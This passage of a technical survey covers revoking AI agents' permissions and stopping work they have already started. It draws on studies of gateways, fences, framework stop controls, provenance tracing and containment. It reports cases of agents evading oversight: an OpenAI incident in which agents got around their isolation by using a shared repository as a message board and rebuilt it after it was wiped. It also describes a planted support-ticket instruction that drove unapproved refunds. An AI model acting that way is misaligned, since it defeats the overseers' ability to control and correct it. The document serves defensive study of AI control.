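No protocol can avoid this choice, even with more retries or better signatures, because none can inform a gateway that its messages can't reach. If a fault cuts the warehouse's gateway off from the retailer at 09:44 and the retailer revokes C at 09:45, the gateway receives the same messages and has the same records as it would on an otherwise identical morning without the revocation. Whatever rule it follows, it must therefore treat C's next request the same way in both cases. Accepting the request is wrong if C has been revoked, and refusing it turns away a healthy C if not.

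The gateway does have a clock, so expiry dates and heartbeats let it treat a long enough silence as a reason to refuse, even though they give it no information. They work when the network is completely down because the firms have agreed in advance to lose C on both mornings.

### Six stages of a revocation

A firm also needs to know when a revocation has finished. Liu and colleagues number the stages from C0 to C5 (the letter has nothing to do with agent C):

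| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the refusal and returned a signed receipt |
| C5 | No action that the revoked permission would have allowed has taken effect at any gateway during a stated period |

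They call a revocation complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. The stages in between are signs of progress.

Reaching C3 shows that a signed notice is safely on the receiver's disk, but not that the revocation has taken effect everywhere. As in the argument about the two mornings, suppose two revocations have identical records up to C3. In one, the receiver passes the notice on, and every gateway closes and refuses C's next request. In the other, the receiver fails to reach one gateway, which accepts C's next request and lets it place an order. A monitor that uses only the records up to C3 must report the same result for both, so it either wrongly reports the second as complete or can never confirm the first. Telling them apart requires evidence from the gateways or from the effects, unless the firms can rely on something stronger, such as gateways that refuse requests whenever they lose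 contact with the receiver.

Even receipts from every gateway don't prove that the revocation is complete. A gateway may have let an order through before it closed, or may have returned a receipt and then failed to apply the rule. C5 therefore relies on records kept where the effects occur, such as the supplier's order book. Liu and colleagues checked three rules against eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. Treating C3 as completion gave the wrong verdict on the other seven, and treating C4 as completion did so on five. The full rule was right on all eight, but they had built their monitor around these same cases.

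The monitor's result covers only the gateways on the firm's list and the period it monitored. If the warehouse installed a ninth gateway last month and nobody added it to the list, the monitor can report that the revocation is complete while C is booking loading bays through that gateway.

### What one failed handoff does

The experiment with 16 machines and eight gateways tested the gap between C3 and C4. In it, 112 of 225 calls took effect after a receiver had stored the revocation. Liu and colleagues sent the notices with Keycloak, an open-source identity server. The blocked path was the only fault. The receiver could still get notices from Keycloak, and its gateways could still take calls. Every call wrote a file or a database row, and the researchers counted those directly instead of relying on the gateways' reports.

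Without the fault, the gateways refused all 225 calls. With it, the calls that went through left 56 files and 56 rows. After the researchers removed the fault, the receiver delivered the notice and the gateways again refused all 225. They repeated the sequence 30 times on each of two separately built installations and got the same result every time. A smaller version with different gateway software also let 112 calls through. Because these results agree, a bug in one program is unlikely to be responsible, but they don't show how often such faults happen in practice.

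Those calls came from a fixed list. To see what a working agent would do, the researchers ran an existing test agent on GPT-4.1-mini through ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. They revoked its permission after its first tool call finished but before it saw the result.

| | Gateways enforced the revocation | Receiver stored it, gateways did not enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
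| Runs with further calls | 17 | 18 |
| Further calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls admitted | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The agent often gave up when the gateways refused it, so it made fewer calls, and the two columns don't compare equal amounts of work. Only four of the study's 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation, passed the check on the finished task, but an agent that fails its task can still alter a database.

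### How quickly one company can stop its own models

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the jobs running models across the company's research infrastructure. The system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Model output also stops if the system itself goes down. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software that runs the models caches each job's authorisation for a short time, so a job can continue until the cached copy expires. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay further.

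At C's normal speed, 35 seconds is three or four decisions, compared with 48 in the invented case. The figure is measured from the decision to act, so it leaves out the time to notice a problem. It also covers only a model's output, not any program the model has already started. OpenAI runs the models, the jobs and the control system itself, so every request for output passes through software it controls. The retailer can't make the forecasting firm's computers check anything, but it could reasonably aim for a similar time at its own gateways. Caching explains most of the 35 seconds at OpenAI, and it could just as easily explain most of the eight minutes at a warehouse.

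### Measuring your own time to enforcement

Documentation rarely gives a firm its true delay, because the delay depends on caches and connections that different people set up at different times. A drill can measure it:

1. List every gateway that accepts the permission, including those at other firms. Create a test agent with the same kind of credential as C and a harmless permission, such as adding rows to a test table.
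2. Send a numbered request through each gateway every second and confirm that the rows appear. If they don't, their absence later will prove nothing.
3. Revoke the test agent. Have it renew its credential at the last moment before the revocation reaches the issuer, since that is the worst case.
4. Record when somebody made the decision, when the issuer recorded it, when each receiver stored it and when each gateway returned a receipt.
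5. Keep sending requests for well over TTL + δ, then find the last row that came through each gateway.
6. Restore the permission and repeat the drill with the path to one gateway blocked. Somebody should get an alarm about the missing receipt. Then switch off the status service and see which actions the gateways still accept.
7. Throughout, run a second test agent that should keep its permission, and count how often a gateway wrongly refuses it.

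The time to enforcement runs from the decision to the last row from the slowest gateway. With one request a second, the true time may be up to a second longer. An average would be misleading. If seven gateways close after one minute and the eighth closes after eight, the average is under two minutes, but an attacker can use the eighth gateway for the full eight minutes.

The times from step 4 show where to look for the delay. If the issuer recorded the revocation three minutes after the decision, shorter-lived credentials won't reduce that delay. If a gateway returned its receipt at once but rows kept appearing, it is probably still using a stored copy of the permission. The retailer should ask the carrier and the warehouse to take part in the drill, because testing only its own gateways would miss the loading bays. It should repeat the drill whenever someone adds a gateway or changes how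 long a gateway stores its answers.

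## Stopping work that is already under way

Once every gateway refuses C, C can't start anything new, but work that passed a gateway earlier can continue. Suppose C sends D an order for 400 cases of bottled water on the retailer's behalf at 09:44, and D queues it. The retailer revokes C's permission at 09:45. At 09:50 D enters the order in the supplier's order system. D works for the supplier and doesn't need the retailer's permission to write to that system, so the order goes through.

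How much a revocation can prevent depends on how far the work has progressed. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted. To prevent that request from taking effect, the firm needs help from the service carrying it out.

### What keeps old authority alive

Zhu and Wang list the things that can preserve, pass on or use authority after the agent that started them has gone. They call these "carriers", but "leftovers" avoids confusion with the transport company that runs B.

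| Leftover | Why it survives the revocation | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Message in a queue | The receiver has it and needs nothing more from C | The receiver refuses messages sent under the old authority |
| Scheduled job or callback | A timer or an outside event starts it later | Somebody disables the trigger, and the service checks authority when the job starts |
| Reservation | The supplier is holding stock, and another agent can confirm the purchase | The supplier refuses the confirmation |
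| Derived credential | C used its token to obtain another one, which has its own expiry date | The issuer finds and cancels everything that came from the first token |
| Operation a provider has accepted | The provider has already checked permission and won't check again | The provider checks again before the effect, or waits for the operation to finish |

A search for running programs would miss most of these, since a queued message or a timer does nothing until its moment comes.

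### Why a receipt, a dead process and a revoked token aren't enough

At 09:46 the retailer might have a receipt showing that C's task was cancelled, confirmation that C's process has ended, and a record that C's token no longer works. All three can be accurate while the order for water is still in D's queue, because they cover only C and the order no longer depends on C.

A cancellation receipt may not even show that C's own task has stopped. *Airlock* compares the stop controls in common protocols and frameworks. Under A2A, a service attempts to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed", and an operator who wants to stop all tasks has to list them and cancel them one by one. Under MCP, the receiver may ignore a cancellation and "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

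Cancelling a job often works only if the job checks for cancellation. *Nexus* (2026), which presents a design for running agents across many machines, reports a test of a job with twelve stages, each of which writes a record. The testers requested cancellation after the third record. In the twelve runs where the job checked for cancellation before each write, it stopped at once. In twelve other runs it didn't check, and it completed every stage, writing eight or nine records after the system had responded to the cancellation request.

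A service's own status figures can mislead in the same way. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested widely used server software by pausing work that already had permission, withdrawing the permission or clearing the queue the work came from, and then letting the work continue. Kubernetes, which manages programs across groups of machines, refused a new request once the permission was gone, but it still saved the object from the paused request in all 30 trials. In NATS, a messaging system, Santos-Grueiro emptied a queue until the counters for stored and pending messages read zero, but a program that had already received one of the messages still published its result in all 30 trials. The counters were correct, but they covered only what was inside NATS. Because Santos-Grueiro paused the work on purpose, the trials show that late effects are possible but don't measure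 how often they happen.

### Four failures of stop controls

Frameworks for building agents include controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether those controls hold back actions in six frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The tests used small fixed programs instead of a language model, so any failure came from the framework.

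| Failure | What happens | Where Khan found it |
|---|---|---|
| Action during an approval pause | An action takes effect while the run waits for a person's decision, so a rejection comes too late | All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action |
| Repeated action on resume | After the approval, the framework restarts the step from the beginning and performs an earlier action again | LangGraph and LangGraph.js |
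| Action after cancellation | The caller gets confirmation of the cancellation, and the action takes effect afterwards | All six, though in most of them only for some kinds of tool |
| Action after timeout | The caller gets a timeout error, and the action takes effect afterwards | LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework |

CrewAI requests human input only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause that could break. It also reports a timeout only after the late work has finished and taken effect, so the caller waits past the deadline and can no longer prevent the action.

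The approval failure occurs because frameworks run several branches of a task at once, and a request for approval pauses only its own branch. If the retailer's agent A asks staff to approve an order and sends the supplier a deposit in the same round of work, the deposit goes out while staff are still reading the request. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph to test when this happens. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval request went ahead during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same branch. In LangGraph, a developer can therefore avoid the problem by making every sensitive action depend on the approval step.

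The failure occurs only when a model proposes a sensitive action and another call in the same turn. Khan let four models plan the work in LangGraph, using three tasks that had often produced such plans. The action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs: 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. Whenever a model proposed such a plan, the framework carried out the action before anyone could object.

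The 215 runs don't show how often the failure happens in everyday use. On a public benchmark of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 batches that contained a sensitive action also contained a harmless lookup, although nine of the 52 from GPT-4o contained two or more sensitive actions. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that call for two actions, such as deploying software and announcing it, the model issued both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also cause the failure. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction, models proposed a refund alongside other calls in 121 of 400 runs, and the refund went out during the pause in all 121. Newer models may plan differently, but the gap will remain in the frameworks unless their developers fix it.

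Khan also searched public bug reports and found 13 that described these kinds of failure. Several concerned missing support for parallel approvals, but none reported an action that had gone ahead during a pause. Users may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release every action before a tool carries it out. The tool first sends the gate the run's number and an identifier for the action. The gate blocks the action if somebody has cancelled the run, if a person has rejected the action, or if the gate has already released it. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until a decision arrives. Otherwise, the gate releases it.

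The gate leaves the framework's faulty scheduling unchanged but holds any action that starts too early. When Khan sent the actions from the four-model test through it, none of the 1,200 runs produced an effect during the pause. It also stopped the failures found in the other frameworks. To see whether the gate interfered with legitimate work, Khan ran 20 customer-service tasks with automatic approval. All 20 changes the agent attempted went through. The median delay was 1.1 milliseconds per write, which is negligible in tasks that took over half a minute, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small loss of performance.

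The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool can act during a pause or after a cancellation, and the gate will have no record of it. To prevent this, Khan also ran the tools under operating-system rules that allowed network connections only to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with a network error, which somebody is likely to notice. Tools that act through shared files or memory need further restrictions.

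The gate also has to recognise a repeated action. Khan's version relies on an identifier that stays the same when the framework reruns a step. Zhou and Zhang describe why this is harder with agents than with ordinary software. After a timeout, an agent may change its plan, split one order into two or switch to another tool. The new request would have a different identifier, so the gate would treat it as a new action. The retailer could guard against this by also setting a total limit, such as 400 cases, and having the gate reserve part of that limit for each order before releasing the order.

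A gate can't recall what it has already released. If it released C's order at 09:44, cancelling C's run at 09:45 changes nothing.

### Checking again, or waiting for earlier work

A provider can stop released work by checking permission a second time, just before the work takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) argues for this because a revocation can come after an agent last checked its permissions. When Santos-Grueiro added a second check to the Kubernetes test, none of the 30 paused requests got through, and all 30 requests that still had permission succeeded. Kubernetes didn't check and save in a single step, so a revocation between the two could still come too late.

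The provider can also delay its confirmation until earlier work has finished. Santos-Grueiro built a fence, a barrier at the point where requests take effect, for Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages. Without the fence, a request that had passed its permission check could still write a message after every server had applied the revocation. With it, each request records which version of the permission Kafka checked and holds a marker until its message is written. A revocation closes that version to new requests, then waits until no markers for it remain before reporting success. Both steps are necessary. Using either step alone let the old request through, in eight test runs each.

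The wait is usually short. Once Kafka's servers had up-to-date records, the fence took a median of 18.6 milliseconds after the permission was deleted. In a prototype on a small test system, it also reduced the number of messages Kafka could handle by 15% to 19%. When Santos-Grueiro delayed an old request, the fence reported success only after that request had finished, and unrelated requests continued in the meantime.

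Such a fence helps establish the last stage in the six-stage scheme for tracking a revocation, that no further effects occur, but it covers only one provider. C's order has passed from the forecasting firm to D and may go on to a warehouse and a bank. Each could report that it has nothing outstanding while a message is still on its way between them.

### Retiring one firm's authority everywhere

Zhu and Wang's protocol, which they call root-scoped quiescence, is a way to establish that one root's old authority can't cause any new effects at any provider. For the order of water, the root is the retailer. The protocol gives each root's authority a version number. If C placed the order for water under version 7 of the retailer's authority, the steps are:

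1. Retire the current authority. The retailer's permission server permanently records that version 7 has ended, and from then on nobody can issue or extend a permission under it. In the same step, the server fixes the list of systems where version 7 could still have an effect, and the list of messages already sent under it.
2. Fence each provider. Every system on the list installs a rule at the point of effect that refuses anything relying on version 7. The fences go up at different times, so each provider compares a request with its own fence, and nobody has to compare clocks. If a provider accepted a request before its fence went up, it signs a receipt to that effect.
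3. List the leftovers. With its fence in place, each provider searches for queued messages, timers, reservations and other work that relies on version 7. It records whether each one has finished, expired, met a refusal, gained acceptance before the fence or moved to another authority.
4. Account for messages in transit. Every message has its own identifier, and each one on the retailer's list needs exactly one record of acceptance, refusal or expiry. If D accepted a message, D's list must also show the work that came from it. Comparing totals isn't enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.
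5. Move shared work only by an explicit step. Work that another root could also authorise may continue, but only after the provider has replaced the old authority with the new one.

The last step prevents two opposite mistakes. Suppose C booked a loading bay for the water under the retailer's authority, and the warehouse would have accepted the carrier's authority instead. Cancelling everything C started would take away a bay the carrier may still want. Leaving the booking alone would keep the retailer's authority in effect after it was withdrawn. The warehouse therefore has to check that the carrier's permission is current and sufficient, then replace the retailer's authority with the carrier's in a single transaction. The booking itself has to stay the same, so that nobody can use the replacement to increase it from one bay to three.

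Step 1 alone wouldn't stop the order for water. It prevents new permissions, but C placed the order at 09:44 under a permission that was valid at the time. Only the fence at the supplier's order system can reject the order.

### Stopped, not stopped or cannot tell

The protocol ends with one of three verdicts. "Stopped" means every provider on the list has a fence and every leftover and message has an acceptable outcome. "Not stopped" means somebody has found work that can still take effect, or an effect the fence should have prevented. "Cannot tell" means nobody has found anything still open, but evidence is missing or contradictory. If the retailer knows of one open order and is also missing a report from the warehouse, the verdict is "not stopped", because the order is open regardless of what the report contains.

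Suppose the supplier's order system installs its fence at 09:48, and everything else has an acceptable outcome. The verdict then depends on what happened to the order for water:

| What the evidence shows | Will the retailer get the water? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| D submitted the order at 09:50, and the fence refused it | No | Stopped |
| D submitted the order at 09:46, and the supplier has signed a receipt showing that it accepted the order before the fence | Yes | Stopped |
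| The order is still open in D's queue | Not if the fence works | Not stopped |
| C sent the order, and complete records show that D neither accepted nor refused it | Not if the fence works | Not stopped |
| D doesn't answer, or its records contradict the supplier's | Unknown | Cannot tell |

In the second row the verdict is "stopped" even though the order goes ahead, because the verdict covers only new effects and the supplier accepted the order before the fence was in place. The verdict also doesn't mean that C is idle, since C may still be working for the carrier.

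If D doesn't answer for an hour, the verdict remains "cannot tell". D may have lost the order, or it may be due to process it at noon, and it would be silent either way. If the retailer took the timeout as confirmation that D had stopped and bought the water elsewhere, it could end up with 800 cases.

Zhou and Zhang recommend asking the service what happened to the original request and, until it answers, counting the purchase against the task's limit in case it went through. Meanwhile, the retailer can call the supplier or tell its bank to hold the payment. These measures limit the damage without changing the verdict.

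A deadline that the provider enforces is different from a timeout. If C's order was valid only until 10:00 and the supplier's system refuses expired orders, a signed record of the expiry counts as an outcome. The retailer would benefit from putting such a deadline on every order an agent places, because it limits how long an unanswered order can remain a risk.

### How small the tests are

Zhu and Wang proved that the protocol never wrongly reports a stop, under assumptions that include a complete list of systems, fences that all work, and true signed records from the providers. An attacker who controlled the supplier's order system could sign a false receipt, and the proof wouldn't apply.

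The experiment had 17 test cases, each with its own temporary permission ledger in a file. No real provider took part, and the "effects" were harmless records. In the most informative cases, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

| What the researchers did after the worker had scheduled the action | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
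| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancelled the task and retired the authority | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, retired the authority and installed a fence | 2 | Refused in both |

The fence also worked in one case where the ledger restarted and in another where a program had loaded the old permissions before the change. Two cases with missing evidence correctly ended in "cannot tell". All 17 cases came out as expected, and a separately written checker gave the same results. When the researchers altered the records in 44 ways and recalculated the digital fingerprints to match, the checker rejected all 44 altered versions.

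These results show that the rules are consistent and that the program follows them, but not how long the protocol would take across four companies or how often it would end in "cannot tell". The comparison between cancelling and fencing is based on five cases, although Santos-Grueiro's trials on real software support the same conclusion.

A firm can test its providers by adding one step to its revocation drill. Before revoking the test agent, it has the agent queue a harmless job, schedule another for ten minutes later, and reserve something. If any of these takes effect after the provider reports a stop, the provider's report covers less than the firm assumed.

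### What a fence leaves standing

A fence does not undo actions that a provider has already committed. If the supplier accepted the order at 09:46, the retailer still owes the money, and reversing the purchase is a separate task that needs its own authority. A fence also cannot take back information that people have already read.

It also can't cover an opaque provider, one that won't list its outstanding work, install a fence, enforce an expiry date or supply a final receipt. Zhu and Wang's proof works like the earlier argument about the gateway's two identical mornings. A provider with nothing left to do and one with a single delayed job under the old authority can look the same from outside, even with more evidence from the other firms. A checker must therefore either wrongly report that the second has stopped or fail to confirm that the first has.

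Sometimes a provider's programming interface offers a safety control that the agent's tool does not expose. Santos-Grueiro traced 20 operations from the provider's interface to the agent's tool. In nine of them, the tool had dropped or weakened a safety control or moved it to a different point. For example, GitHub's interface can refuse to merge code that has changed since it was approved, but the MCP tool tested provided no way to request that check. In a trial, the tool merged the changed code.

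The retailer should therefore find out what a provider's interface offers before letting an agent place orders there. If the provider is opaque, the retailer can restrict its agents to requests whose completion it could tolerate, or require staff to approve each order before an agent sends it, because once C has sent an order to such a provider, the retailer may never get a verdict other than "cannot tell".

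## Holding back outputs that other systems have already used

A fence at the supplier's order system can refuse everything that depends on the permission the retailer gave C, but it lets A's orders through because A has its own permission to place them. If A has already read a bad forecast, it may keep ordering the wrong goods after C is gone.

*Airlock* measured how quickly this happens in a small smart-home service. A planning agent gives a device schedule to an assistant, which answers questions and switches a desk lamp. One entry in the schedule is wrong, and the assistant's conversation memory carries it from one request to the next. When an alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, 15 of the 81 tasks had typically used the wrong entry, and the assistant had sent seven wrong lamp commands. Thirteen more were still to come, the first 7.6 seconds after the alert.

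Blocking the planner's schedule worked perfectly if the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule. When the alert came later, the same measure let through all 13 commands, as many as doing nothing. Cancelling queued commands would hardly have helped either. In seven other test workflows, 76 harmful effects were still preventable when the alert came, but agents had issued the command for only one of them. The other 75 would come from work that hadn't started.

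### Tracing what a bad output has reached

To find that work, the firms need a provenance graph, with arrows from each output to whatever used it. A delegation graph, which shows who may act for whom, would miss some of these links because agents also share information when neither has delegated anything to the other, as when B sends A its delivery times.

Let X₀ be the outputs or tasks that the alert identifies as faulty. In *Airlock*'s definition, a piece of work v is tainted if it belongs to X₀, or if it used some tainted u and

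t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v).

Here t_taint(u) is the time u became tainted and t_use(u → v) is the time v used it. The timing condition matters because an agent can produce good output for hours before it reads anything bad.

Suppose that C's 09:20 forecast was its only bad one:

| Time | Event | Tainted? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | A reads B's delivery times and plans the warehouse shifts | No, because B hasn't read the forecast yet |
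| 09:20 | C forecasts sales of 4,000 cases of bottled water instead of 400 | Yes, this is the source |
| 09:22 | B reads the forecast and books an extra lorry for 09:43 | Yes |
| 09:25 | A sees the extra lorry in B's new delivery times and schedules a water order for 10:00 | Yes, although A hasn't read the forecast itself |
| 09:30 | A schedules a milk order from the shops' own sales records | Depends on how finely the system records inputs |

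Without the timing condition, the trace would also mark the warehouse shifts. The milk order is harder to exclude, because *Airlock*'s system treats a task as having used everything it received unless the task declares its inputs, and it links successive turns of a conversation. If A planned both orders in one conversation, the system would hold the milk order too.

An arrow records that A received something, but doesn't prove that it affected what A did. Tracking tools for ordinary software follow copied values, but a language model rewords what it reads. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, point out that a bad input can also change which action an agent chooses without appearing in that action, or stay in memory for days before an agent uses it. Their auditor looks for similar meaning as well as similar words. If it finds neither, it removes or alters the suspect input and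 tests whether the agent would still have acted the same way.

The researchers tested the auditor on 400 scenarios they wrote themselves. It found 93.5% of the real flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. It works on logs after the event, so it couldn't intercept the water order, but it could help staff decide whether to release the milk. A survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), likewise concludes that a system needs to check where a value came from and how an agent used it, as well as what the value contains.

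### Stopping only the tainted work

The system in *Airlock* combines a provenance graph with a delegation tree. Each task in the tree has one parent, and its permissions can't exceed either its parent's or those the administrator gave its agent:

Scope(child) ⊆ Grant(child's agent) ∩ Scope(parent).

Each site, usually one machine, runs a control program that handles and logs every message and action. Agents never hold device passwords. A central coordinator collects the logs, builds the provenance graph and operates switches at the sites. It can pause a task, hold its outputs, hold a single queued effect or revoke a permission.

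The default response is full quarantine. The coordinator follows the taint forward from the alert, pauses every tainted task, stops it from sending anything, and holds every tainted output and pending effect. For the retailer, this would stop the water order and the extra lorry, along with everything else A and B were doing in those tasks.

The alternative is a minimum cut, the cheapest set of switches that separates the tainted work from the effects the operator wants to protect. Each switch has a cost, an estimate of the healthy work it would stop. A switch counts only if it can act in time:

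now + β + L < d

L is how long the site takes to act, β is the time allowed for making the decision, and d is the earliest moment the effect could happen. The prototype set L to 0.4 seconds and β to 0.05 seconds, so it counted a switch only against effects more than 0.45 seconds away.

In the invented case, the alert comes at 09:40, and the times below include the decision:

| Switch | Healthy work lost | Acts by | Effect due | Counts? |
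|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold A's water order | $20 | 09:41 | 10:00 | Yes |
| Pause A | $400 | 09:41 | 10:00 | Yes |
| Hold the lorry at the depot | $20 | 09:45 | 09:43 | No |
| Pause B before it sends the lorry out | $600 | 09:42 | 09:43 | Yes |

The cheapest cut that works is to hold the water order and pause B, which costs $620. Pausing both agents would cost $1,000. If we ignored deadlines, the two $20 holds would look cheapest, but they would not stop the lorry from leaving.

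Finding the minimum-weight cut is NP-hard if switches can overlap arbitrarily. Most of the system's switches are nested, though. Pausing a task also holds its outputs, and holding its outputs also blocks each permission it might use. For nested switches, a standard network-flow calculation gives the exact answer, and it took about 0.03 milliseconds. Slower exact methods handle the other cases.

### Fencing first and releasing later

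The coordinator's map is out of date as soon as it is drawn, because agents keep reading and sending while the coordinator calculates. Sites can also be slower than planned. The busiest one occasionally took 2.3 seconds to act on a command. The system therefore starts with more holds than it may need and removes some later:

1. Fence. The coordinator applies a first cut and labels all the work that taint could still reach, so that the sites hold anything new coming from it. If an effect is due too soon for the cut to be safe, the coordinator also holds everything it can that leaves the tainted work.
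2. Check. Each site confirms that its switches are on and gives its position in its log at that moment. The coordinator reads every log up to that position, recalculates the taint, and checks that no route to a protected effect remains.
3. Release. The coordinator finds the cheapest cut on the updated map and lifts the temporary holds that the cut doesn't need. Permissions it has revoked stay revoked.

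The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, no tainted work can cause a protected effect once the check has succeeded. In the main tests, the check took a median of 0.18 seconds to succeed, and effects could still escape before then. If a site doesn't answer, the system reports that containment is unknown and keeps every hold. Containment also depends on the labels in the fencing step. When the researchers labelled too little of the work in a simplified model, taint escaped in 31 of 400 runs even after the check.

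### How much healthy work survives

The main comparisons used seven agents at three sites. The agents followed fixed scripts instead of running language models, and every alert correctly named the faulty output. A run counted as clean if no tainted work caused a protected effect after the alert. The last column gives the median share of at-risk healthy work that finished without being redone.

| Response | Clean runs | Healthy work kept |
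|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

LangGraph's controls had the same weakness. Cancelling the run was clean in all 18 tests but kept none of the work. Blocking the bad output and resuming was clean in only six. Returning to an earlier checkpoint was also clean, but it kept only 16% of the work without repeating it.

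The gap between 83% and 100% means less than it seems to, because in matched runs the cut kept only 2.9 percentage points more healthy work than quarantine on average, which could be chance. The cut had a clear advantage when tainted tasks kept starting new tasks and taking extra actions. In ten runs of each method under those conditions, the cut kept all of the healthy work and quarantine kept 54%.

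Two simpler versions also did well. In 54 runs, holding tainted outputs and effects without pausing any agents was clean every time and kept 94% of the work. Choosing switches by a rule of thumb kept as much work as choosing them by exact calculation. Stopping every task downstream of the source, whether or not it had read anything bad, was equally clean but kept only 38%. So in ordinary workloads, most of the benefit seems to come from knowing what each task has read. A firm could reasonably start with tracing and simple holds. The researchers didn't test either simpler version on the testbed under the heaviest spread.

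### Real lamps and real language models

*Airlock* also reports 161 runs in which language models controlled real lamps. The agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, using six combinations of models. In most runs, the researchers corrupted one booking, and the agent that read it always treated it as correct. Without containment, runs with the Qwen model produced 60 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert, and 20 runs with other models produced 75. Runs with quarantine or the cut produced none. The lamps' history confirmed that none of the 704 commands the gateways held had reached a lamp.

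When the bad booking reached the planning agent, quarantine blocked all of the assistant's output, so none of the users' six questions were answered. With the cut, which blocked only commands and announcements, the assistant answered five of the six correctly.

It could do that because the bad booking affected only one question. In the desk-lamp service, the researchers hadn't listed answers among the effects to protect, so after a late alert the assistant also kept answering questions while the cut was in place. None of those answers was correct, because the bad schedule was already in its memory and the cut doesn't repair memory. A retailer that protected only orders and payments could stop the order for extra water and still give its managers the wrong sales figures.

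### When the coordinator falls behind

The system failed when it was scaled up. A workflow of 63 agents ran 22 times, spread over 16, 32 or 63 sites. Only one run, on 16 sites, was clean, and none of the six runs on 63 sites was. The check after fencing did not succeed in any run.

The coordinator still typically chose a response within half a second, but at 63 sites, log entries typically reached it 52 to 91 seconds late, so it couldn't identify which tasks had just read the bad output. It never wrongly reported that it had contained the fault. The simulator had missed the problem because it treated logs as arriving instantly. It predicted that all ten runs at 32 sites would be clean, but none of them were.

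All the sites shared two physical computers, so another installation's limit might be higher or lower. The researchers suggest splitting the log collection among several machines. Before relying on tracing, a firm should compare the delay in its logs with the time its agents take to act. If entries arrive a minute late and A places an order ten seconds after reading a forecast, tracing can't stop the order unless the gateway routinely holds orders for longer than a minute.

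### A true source, complete records and a fault that doesn't adapt

The proof and most of the results assume that the alert names the true source. Often the first sign of trouble will instead be a symptom, such as an absurd water order. The system can then search backwards for the source. In simulation, the true source was among its top three suspects 97% of the time but ranked first only 37% of the time. In 36 further runs, the researchers gave the system one symptom and let it start from its top suspect, which was always the task that had shown the symptom. Twenty-seven runs were clean, and all nine failures came from a workflow in which one bad plan fed several branches. If the retailer held only A's order, B's lorry would still leave. It would be safer to hold everything that drew on any of the leading suspects until somebody finds the source.

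Every message and action also has to pass through a site that records it. If an employee emails C's forecast to a colleague, who types it into A's instructions, no arrow connects C and A.

The researchers also exclude faults that adapt to escape the controls. *Airlock* describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 in which agents did get around their isolation. They had legitimate credentials for a shared software repository and used it as a message board. OpenAI stopped the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Quarantining the old messages wouldn't have been enough, because the agents still had an open channel.

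### Cutting links, filtering claims or repairing the source

Other methods are simpler, but they act at different points in the spread of an error. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that scores every agent after each round of conversation and cuts suspicious agents' outgoing links for the next round. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, the attack success rate started at 29.1%. Three rounds later, it was 45.9% without the defence and 27.5% with it. Cutting links largely stopped the attack from spreading but did little for the agents it had already reached, a weakness that also appeared in *Airlock*'s tests.

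In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a filter to check each message before other agents read it. The filter splits the message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims the system has confirmed. It passes claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it. It forwards the rest with a warning or verifies them first, depending on how strict the operator wants it to be. Without a filter, one planted error eventually reached every agent in five of the six frameworks the researchers tested.

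In three of those frameworks, the filter kept the planted error out of the final result in 89% of runs on the setting that used the fewest tokens and 94% on the strictest, which used nearly three times as many tokens per successful run. When agents only reviewed their own work, they kept the error out in 32% of runs. The filter was less reliable on LangGraph, where its success rate on the lowest-token setting fell to 58% under one type of attack.

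Blocking was essential. When the researchers let the filter check claims but not block them, only 3.1% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. So labelling C's forecast as suspect will do little good if A can still read it. The retailer would also have trouble checking the forecast against confirmed facts, because nobody knows on Tuesday morning how much water the shops will sell that day. Once the forecast has spread, filtering at the source is too late. In *Airlock*'s tests, blocking only the faulty agent's direct outputs after the alert left three of 54 runs clean.

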